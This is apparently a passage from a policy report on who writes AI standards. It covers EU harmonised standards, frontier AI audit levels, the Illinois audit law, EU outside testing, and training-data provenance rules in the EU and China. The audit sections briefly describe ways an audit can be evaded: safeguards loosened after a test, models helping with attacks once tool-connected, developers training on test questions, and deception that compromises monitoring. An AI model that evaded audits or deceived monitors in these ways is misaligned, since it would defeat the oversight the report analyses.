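Even a restriction short of withdrawal can have practical consequences. Suppose the Commission restricted the citation of a future accuracy standard because its tests for face recognition were too weak. The stadium company could no longer rely on internal control alone and would need a notified body to assess the part of its software affected by the restriction, even though the rest of the standard still gave it a presumption of conformity.

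### What the courts changed

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the Commission's responsibility for standards in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). The case arose from an Irish dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. It did not decide whether a court could also strike one down.

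The court said the Commission's duties included "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and a check of the final text. The Commission later tightened its procedures by revising its template for standardisation requests, giving its officials guidance on checking standards before citation, and moving citations to the part of the Official Journal used for legislation. The seven counsellors in JTC 21 and the review of February 2025 are later examples of this closer supervision.

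The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned public access. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must have free access to the law.

The judgment threatens the standards bodies' income from sales, but the Commission reads it narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the judgment does not cover drafts or the minutes of meetings. On this reasoning, the Commission would have to give EN 18286 to anyone who asked after its citation in October 2026, but could have refused a request made a month earlier. It can still refuse requests for the working papers that would explain why JTC 21 chose a particular rule.

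During the public enquiry, outsiders see the proposed text but not the discussion behind it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that this was too little openness for rules with legal effects. It wanted the Commission to publish working papers and the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that it did not hold the agendas, minutes or affiliations the group had requested, and that disclosing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

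The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), closed the case without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies became more transparent. She can make recommendations but cannot force the Commission to follow them.

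A 2012 regulation on European standardisation contains many of these controls, including the rules on requests, citation and formal objections. The Commission published an evaluation of that regulation in June 2025 and proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026, eight days before the citation of EN 18286 took effect. Parliament and the Council must still approve the proposal, and the remaining AI standards will follow the 2012 rules until a new regulation applies.

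## Who decides what an AI safety audit checks and who may carry it out?

Harmonised standards set out what companies must do. An audit also needs rules for auditors, including who qualifies and what they may see. ISO and IEC have written most of these rules for audits of company procedures. Nobody has yet settled them for safety audits of the most capable AI models, and much depends on what each developer agrees with its auditor.

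### The choices in an audit standard

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to check that its AI model will not help criminals break into computer networks. Someone has to decide what the auditor examines, what counts as a pass, what evidence the auditor sees, who can be an auditor and how the result is reported. An audit standard settles some of these questions in advance, and the developer and auditor settle the rest in their contract. The developer has an advantage in that negotiation because it is paying.

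| Choice | Who gains from a loose rule | Who gains from a strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers whose riskiest systems fall outside it | The public, and auditors, who can charge for more work |
| Pass criteria | Developers with weak safeguards | Developers that already meet the criteria |
| Evidence and access | Developers, which reveal fewer secrets | Anyone who has to rely on the result |
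| Independence and competence | Developers looking for a friendly auditor | Auditors who qualify and face less competition |
| Form of the verdict | Developers that want a simple certificate to show customers | Buyers and regulators who want to compare companies |

A narrow scope can make an accurate audit misleading. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe several ways this can happen. The auditor might test the public version of a model while the developer's own staff use a riskier version without safeguards. The developer might loosen a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window might still help with an attack when connected to other software. Or the developer might protect its public service well but not the model's files, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore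 want auditors to examine the whole company rather than one product.

Pass criteria can be looser than they appear. Hadfield and Clark describe numerical limits that a national standards committee in China has set for generative AI services. Each developer must build a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested, so a model tested on 500 can answer 25 and still pass. Because the developer builds the question bank, a company whose questions are easy could pass with a weaker model than a company whose questions are hard. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, which stops developers from passing with a model that refuses everything.

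Strict rules on independence can conflict with strict rules on competence, because many experts on the most capable models own shares in the companies that make them. Excluding all shareholders might leave too few qualified people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, but would let other specialists on the team keep theirs if they disclose them.

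### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

For ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, there is already a chain of organisations that check one another.

| Organisation | Standard it has to meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body |
| Certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Other accreditation bodies, through peer review |

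ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. SC 42 wrote both 42001 and 42006, so it influences what auditors check and who may carry out the audits.

According to its contents list (ISO, 2025), 42006 covers conflicts of interest, the competence of auditors, their access to documents and the wording of certificates. It also has a mandatory annex on how long an audit should take, which should make it harder for certifiers to undercut one another by offering shorter audits.

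The competence rules affect who can enter the business. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market that needs specific criteria for certifiers' staff. Strict criteria favour certifiers that can afford AI specialists over firms that have mostly audited other subjects. But the standards do not make accreditation compulsory, so an unaccredited firm can still sell a 42001 certificate, although a careful buyer may not give it much weight.

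Because the certificate covers only procedures, it does not show how safely a particular model behaves. Suppose two developers each require staff to test a new model and a senior manager to decide whether to release it. One model gives dangerous help in 2% of tests and the other in 20%. If both managers record the results, give reasons for their decision and approve the release, both companies could keep their certificates.

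If the second company had set its own limit of 5%, releasing the model would have broken the company's own rule, and an auditor could have reported that. But the company chooses the limit, and this freedom to set its own aims is part of why the European Commission did not accept the standard for the AI Act.

Timing also limits the certificate, which normally lasts three years with a check at least once a year. A developer may release several models between checks. According to ISO (2025), 42006 can form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products, but someone would still have to write requirements for the products themselves, such as the largest acceptable share of dangerous answers.

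### Four levels of audit for the most capable models

Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of the most capable AI models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that he objects to AI companies judging the safety of their own models. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

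In AVERI's main proposal, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much must be taken on trust. With "black-box" access, an auditor can send a model requests and read its answers. "White-box" access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access is between the two.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
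|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, safety records, samples of logs and interviews with staff | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
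| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus unannounced inspections and checks on computer hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The same finding can therefore mean different things depending on the audit's level. An auditor might report no evidence that a model can help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-1, the auditor has tested the model for a few weeks and largely accepted what the company said about it. At AAL-2, the auditor has repeated some of the company's tests and would probably notice if the company had published only the favourable ones. An auditor can rule out a large secret training project only at AAL-3, by accounting for how the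 company uses its computers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They expected AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, and only if large investments began soon.

Access is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Cost estimates are very uncertain, but even $5 million a year would be only 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Giving auditors access would mean showing outsiders a developer's most valuable secrets, and each additional person who sees them could leak them. Under the proposal, auditors could work on the company's premises or through secure computer systems that also prevent the company from watching the tests, because a company that sees the questions could train its next model to answer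 them.

Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could benefit from more audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models for developers, and UL Solutions, a safety-testing company. These organisations have an interest in audits with a wide scope and deep access, while developers would benefit from narrower audits with less access. The contributors' interest does not make the proposal wrong, and their organisations are among the few with relevant experience.

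The levels also don't define what an auditor should accept as safe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier audits. An auditor could reach AAL-3, establish exactly what a model can do, and still have no agreed rule for deciding whether the company should release it.

### Illinois requires an audit without naming a standard

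California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI developers. DLA Piper (2026) sees the three laws as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

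The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, protects the model from theft, and incorporates national and international standards. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements and with its own framework.

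The developer therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit. Suppose two companies test their models on simulated break-ins to computer networks. Company A's framework rules out releasing a model that succeeds more than 10% of the time, and company B's sets the limit at 40%. If each company releases a model that succeeds 25% of the time, only company A has exceeded its own limit.

| | Company A | Company B |
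|---|---|---|
| Limit in its own framework | 10% | 40% |
| Test result | 25% | 25% |
| Auditor's finding | Breach of the framework | No breach |
| Possible fine for a first violation | Up to $1 million | None |

The models are equally dangerous, but only the company with the stricter promise is in trouble. This gives developers a reason to promise less. The law reduces the problem by making frameworks public, so customers and legislators can see company B's higher limit. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish a justification within 30 days.

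The Act gives less detail on how to conduct the audit. Auditors must have access to experts in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from accounting, where established bodies write the standards. The Act does not name an equivalent body for AI or require a state agency to write criteria or approve auditors.

Auditors will probably work out the first audit methods in negotiation with the developers that hire them. The Illinois attorney general can seek a fine if a developer fails to obtain the required audit, so a court might eventually decide whether a superficial audit meets the requirement. A standards body could also publish a method. If auditors came to treat that method as generally accepted, the body would influence the Illinois audits even though the legislature gave it no role.

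A federal rule could displace these methods. The Act directs the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict, and a developer may then comply with one of those instead. The federal document must itself require independent audits, so a voluntary guide like those NIST publishes would not be enough.

The other choices are a mixture of strict and loose:

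- **Access:** The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes, which could make a critical finding harder to defend.
- **Independence:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer, or how often a developer can change auditors.
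- **Verdict:** The auditor must describe any material breaches, assess the company's internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The lead auditor must also sign the report. This may help, since research on financial auditing cited by Brundage and colleagues found that signatures improve results. The law requires far more than a certificate, but an auditor could comply with an examination anywhere between AAL-1 and AAL-3.

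### The EU's code requires outside testing

When developers of the most advanced models sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they agree to let independent outsiders test those models for "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led its drafting.

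The outside evaluators test the model itself, rather than checking whether the company follows its procedures. They may need access to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days suitable for most tests. This is similar in length to AAL-1, but the access can be as deep as in AAL-2. Developers may not store or analyse the test questions and answers without the evaluators' permission.

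A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as an earlier model that meets the code's conditions, or if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. A public call lasting 20 business days can be enough of a search. A developer that finds no evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to wait for one to become available.

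The second exception gives developers some leeway. A company that offers a low fee and little time may attract no suitable applicants, and its rivals may already employ the best candidates. How much the exception matters will depend on how closely the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, examines the company's search for applicants.

The code itself sets the qualifications for outside evaluators. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets. Members of a testing team might have a doctorate, have developed a well-known test or have three years of relevant work experience. No accreditation body checks whether evaluators meet these requirements, and the developer appoints them. Once the results are in, the developer also decides, under its own framework, how much risk is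 acceptable.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Illinois audit | EU outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Company procedures | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | The model's abilities and safeguards |
| Who sets the criteria | SC 42, with room for the company's own aims | The legislature and the developer | The code sets rules for testing; the developer decides what risk is acceptable |
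| Who approves the outsider | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | Nobody besides the developer | Nobody besides the developer |
| Role of standards bodies | They wrote the standard and the rules for certifiers | The Act names none | Developers may be able to rely on international standards |

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission promises in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models, test them itself and order changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, a public authority, can therefore check a lenient evaluator's work by repeating it. Illinois officials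 can request the audit report, but the Act does not give them similar power to test models.

Standards bodies may gain a larger role in Europe later. According to the code's introduction, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. Harmonised standards could eventually replace the code. If the Commission cites a harmonised standard on model testing, the committee that wrote it will have decided much of what evaluators do.

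For now, outsiders are starting to use the code itself as a reference. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight AI companies, three of them Chinese, against the code's rules on evaluators.

### Standards from evaluators and insurers

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, has issued AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, evaluators' payment cannot depend on the results, they must disclose conflicts of interest, and they should be free to choose their own methods. Reports should identify the evaluator and any limits on access or publication.

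AEF-1 could strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations with developers. Developers now usually agree a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. If one evaluator insists on publishing its findings, a developer can hire another that does not. That becomes harder if all the respected evaluators insist on the same minimum terms. But AEF-1 has no legal force, and a developer can still look for an evaluator that does not insist on those terms.

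Insurers could turn a private standard into a commercial requirement. Suppose a bank wants insurance against mistakes by the AI model it uses to answer customers. The insurer charges $400,000 a year, or $250,000 if the model has passed a particular audit. The bank would pay up to $150,000 a year more for a model that had passed, so the model's developer would have a reason to choose that audit over others.

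Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others offer special cover for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to clarify who is insured against what, so that companies know which risks they bear themselves. They also think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the highly uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer can use past claims to estimate the cost of wrong answers from a bank's AI system, but it has no claims history for an AI-assisted biological attack. A standard designed around insurance would probably concentrate on everyday risks.

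Market pressure is also weak for some developers, because a bank or an insurer has little influence over a firm that doesn't need its business. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling to outside customers a priority.

### Licensed private regulators and the problem of lenient auditors

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private organisations to do much of the work of regulating AI. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate. A government would decide what result it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch.

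For example, a government might want high confidence that terrorists cannot use AI models to make biological weapons. A panel of experts would assess companies that specialise in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and license those whose methods were good enough. Each licensed company would then set detailed requirements for the developers that hired it. The licensed companies would compete to test models cheaply and to invent better tests, but the government's goal would stay the same for all of them.

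Licensing private regulators would divide the power that a standards committee now holds. Elected governments would choose the goal, and private regulators would choose the methods. Countries could also license different regulators without first agreeing on a single standard. One country might accept a regulator that inspects the data used to train face-recognition software, while another accepts only regulators that test the finished product.

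The obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. The same problem arises wherever a company selects and pays its own auditor. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million from a developer over the next five years and then discovers a serious fault. It thinks it has a 60% chance of losing the client if it reports the fault. If it hides the fault, there is a 10% chance that a government inspector will find out and withdraw its licence, which would cost it $20 million.

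| | Report the fault | Hide the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with a 10% chance of discovery | $3 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss with a 20% chance of discovery | $3 million | $4 million |

When inspection is weak, an auditor chosen and paid by the developer does better by hiding the fault, because reporting it would lose the auditor money. Doubling the chance that the fault is discovered makes reporting the better choice. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor would also do this.

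Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on inspection. They argue that a government could watch five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies, and that the regulators would have a reason to expose competitors that cheat. They accept that this kind of arrangement has failed before. Credit-rating agencies gave misleading ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and US aviation officials relied too heavily on Boeing's own checks before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark attribute the first failure to a lack of government oversight and legal liability, and the second partly to underfunded oversight. If they are right, licensing will work only where a government is willing to fund it.

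Brundage and colleagues put more emphasis on the auditor's independence. They recommend standard contracts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit. At AAL-3 and above, they would not let the developer pay the auditor. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

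The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to avoid depending on one client. In financial auditing, a common warning sign is a single client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor needs at least seven. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules. If there were 12 and each hired one auditor, only one auditor could have seven clients, which would leave little competition. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could earn part of their income from other work.

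Governments would also struggle to measure whether a private regulator had succeeded. For self-driving cars, they could compare accident rates. But biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be almost no evidence of which regulator's tests were better. An overseer would have to judge the tests directly, for instance by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion.

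## Who decides what must be recorded about training data?

Auditors depend on a developer's records to find out what data a model was trained on. These records, called training-data provenance, cover where the data came from, under what rights the developer used it, and how the developer processed it. The European Commission, a Chinese standards committee and several industry groups have written rules or formats for such records. These rules and formats differ mainly in how much detail they require and who can see it.

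Marking AI-generated output is different from recording the provenance of training data, because a mark shows that a machine made a picture but not which pictures the machine learned from. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that EU law treats marking and the disclosure of training content as separate duties. China has a separate standard for marks, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The two overlap when one model's output becomes training data for another, because a mark helps the second developer recognise that output.

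### What a record can reveal

Suppose a developer copies 2 million posts from a cooking forum between January and June 2025. On 10 March, the forum's owner blocks AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. A full record might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | What someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The web address of each post | A member can check whether the developer used her recipes |
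| Licence | Non-commercial use only | An auditor can see that selling the model may breach the forum's terms |
| Consent | None from members | A privacy authority can ask what legal basis the developer had |
| Collection date | The day the developer copied each post | The forum's owner can see whether copying continued after 10 March |
| Processing | Software removed user names and duplicates | An auditor can test whether any names remain |

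Less detailed fields would hide much of this. If the date field contains only "January to June 2025", the owner cannot tell whether the developer ignored the block. If the source field contains only "food websites", the owner may never learn that the developer used the forum.

Before regulators took up the subject, such records were often poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by experts in law and AI, traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. Developers used these datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for around 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%, so a developer that relied on a site's licence field could easily have broken the real terms. The audit covered widely used collections rather than a random sample, and it excluded the much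 larger web crawls that developers use for pre-training, the first stage.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office. The Office drafted the template after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). No standards body had a formal role in writing it.

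The Commission decided that a summary need not list individual works. How much the public learns depends on how the developer got the data, as the forum's posts illustrate:

| How the developer got the posts | What the summary must show |
|---|---|
| With its own crawler | The forum's domain name, if it is in the top 10% by amount of content copied |
| From a free public dataset | The dataset's name and a link, if the dataset is large; otherwise a general description |
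| Under a licence from the forum's owner | That the developer licensed some text |
| From a data broker, without a licence from the rights holders | The dataset's name, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |

A developer has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used for training. No developer therefore has to name more than 33 public text datasets. The domain list covers only sites the developer crawled itself, so a forum's owner could search it, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the developer had never used the forum.

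The 10% rule also leaves out most websites. A large developer that copied content from 3 million domains would list 300,000 of them. A small company has to list only 5% of the domains it copied from or 1,000, whichever is fewer, so after the same crawl it would list 1,000. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but developers can refuse.

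Other fields are similarly broad. Developers give only the months in which their crawling began and ended. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). But they must name any model on the market that they used to generate training data, which may reveal that they trained on a competitor's output.

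The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check the training data work by work. Someone who suspects that a summary is incomplete may therefore have to prove it another way, for example in a copyright case.

### Who has published a summary?

The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar document that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

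They scored all five documents against 242 criteria. "Transparency" covered whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covered whether readers could find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
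| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document answered a question about public data with the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The scores mostly measure how well a developer filled in the template, not how much an outsider learns from it. Bria AI did well partly because it used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. One researcher scored each document and another checked those scores, so the scoring was not fully independent.

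In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that if small teams can publish a summary, well-funded companies can too. The argument is persuasive about cost, but a company facing copyright claims has more to lose from naming its sources than an open-source project that describes its data anyway.

The AI Office began using its new powers in late August 2026. It sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That figure excludes any company that joined the talks but still published nothing. The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for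 information*, considers them less simple than the title suggests.

### Dataset records for high-risk systems

JTC 21, the committee drafting standards for the AI Act, is working on a separate dataset standard, EN 18284. It will matter most for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Article 10 of the Act already requires makers of these systems to address where their data came from and how they collected it, but gives little detail on what a good record looks like.

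According to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the draft covers how to create and manage datasets, with methods for measuring whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined a version from June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. It had clauses on raw data, on the labels people add to data, and on keeping test data independent of training data. He also asked how anyone could standardise legal phrases such as "strictly necessary".

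The choice of measure can decide whether a dataset passes. Suppose a company trains recruitment software on 10,000 past applications, 30% of them from women. The dataset represents the company's past applicants well, but it represents potential applicants badly if women make up 47% of the workforce. The committee could require either comparison, or let the company choose and record its reasons.

Companies that follow the draft get no presumption of conformity. Even a finished standard would mainly produce records for the company and its assessors, and the forum's members would not see them.

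### Formats that companies can choose to use

Companies that buy data also want to know where it came from. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, published its own provenance standards in July 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 members wrote them, including IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart. According to Bobbit in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, the alliance identified eight core areas of metadata (information that describes other data).

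In March 2025, the standards organisation OASIS announced that it would set up a committee to develop these standards further (OASIS, 2025). Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat sponsored the committee, and OASIS lists chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. In May 2026, the committee approved a draft for public review with six votes, one more than it needed, according to Kelly Cullinane's *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026).

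A few votes can therefore settle a draft that later spreads through contracts. If a bank refuses to buy data without an OASIS record, its suppliers will have to fill in the committee's fields. These companies are likely to care most about whether they can use a dataset legally and safely, which may not require naming everyone whose work is in it.

Croissant, a format from the benchmarking group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a form that software can read, so that developers can load datasets from different sites with the same tools. This gives people a reason to use it without legal pressure, as with other compatibility standards. But software cannot check whether the licence entry is correct, and the 2023 audit found that many such entries were wrong.

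### Signals for refusing AI training

A provenance record describes what a developer did. Website owners also need a way to state in advance what they allow. Many use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, but it was not designed to distinguish AI training from other uses such as search.

The IETF, which writes internet protocols, set up a group in January 2025 to write a common vocabulary for publishers' preferences about AI crawlers. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the group had planned to finish by September but did not get the response it expected to its final call for comments. According to March 2026 notes on the group's work, the call had failed to produce consensus, and the chairs were removing disputed terms to reach a smaller first version.

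In August 2026 the vocabulary was still a draft. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) states at the start that it does not reflect the group's consensus. A companion draft on how to attach the signals to web content had expired, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page.

The definitions matter because a signal can express only the choices in its vocabulary. If one category covered both training and AI-powered search, a newspaper that refused training would also disappear from those search results. Some newspapers would allow training because they need the readers who come from search. With separate categories, they could refuse training and still appear in the results.

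The IETF is not writing enforcement provisions, so the consequences for a developer that ignores a signal will depend on other rules. The EU template requires developers to name the opt-out methods they respect. China's rules prohibit collecting pages that robots.txt excludes, which makes a voluntary web convention something an assessor can check.

### China's numerical limits

China has the most specific rules. In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under this document, companies should submit a safety assessment when they file a public AI service with the authorities. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else.

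Many of the limits concern "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means content that poses any of 29 listed risks. The risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. A dataset can therefore fail because of political content that would be lawful elsewhere.

Two national standards followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) kept the main limits on training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) added detailed provenance rules. Together they contain these tests:

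| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned with keywords or other software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Source details attached to the data | 1,000 items for each type of source | All required details present |

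The 2024 document applied the 4,000-item and 10% samples to the training data as a whole. The 2025 basic requirements apply them separately to text, images, audio and video, so a developer cannot offset bad images with a large amount of clean text.

The provenance rules require far more detail than the EU template. For an item from a website, the record must give the web address of the item or of the page it came from. For an item from an outside dataset, it must name the dataset and the organisation behind it. For an item from a user, it must identify the service and the user. Identifying the user makes consent easier to check, but it also links that person to what they wrote, so the record becomes sensitive.

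Which data a developer must reject depends on what counts as one source. The basic requirements allow a source to be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 100 websites of equal size, and four of them consist entirely of prohibited content. If the dataset is the source, it passes the 5% limit because only 4% of its content is prohibited, but if each website is a source, the developer must reject those four.

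The specification also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources of text in one language. A developer that crawled a million websites could comply only by grouping them into larger sources, and applying the 5% limit to those groups would reveal less about each website.

Chinese developers helped write the rules they have to follow. The 2025 basic requirements list Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafters, alongside universities and government bodies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how closely companies follow the standards, and that the standards body, TC260, often delays publishing them. The basic requirements, for example, appeared on its website two months after they were issued.

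### What a sample of 4,000 can detect

In a sample of 4,000 items, a developer passes the human check if no more than 160 are unacceptable. Chance affects the result. If 5% of the whole dataset is unacceptable, a random sample will contain 200 such items on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A result of 160 or fewer would be almost three standard deviations below the average, which is very unlikely. The same calculation for other datasets gives:

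| Unacceptable share of the whole dataset | Average number in the sample | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | More than 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

The test is therefore good at distinguishing a dataset with 3% unacceptable content from one with 5%. This holds whether the dataset has a million items or a billion, as long as the sample is random and the readers recognise unacceptable content when they see it.

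Sampling is much worse at finding rare but dangerous material. Suppose one document in 100,000 contains useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A dataset of a billion documents would contain 10,000 of them, but a sample of 4,000 would have only a 4% chance of including any. Even if it included one, the dataset could still pass, because the limit allows 160 unacceptable items.

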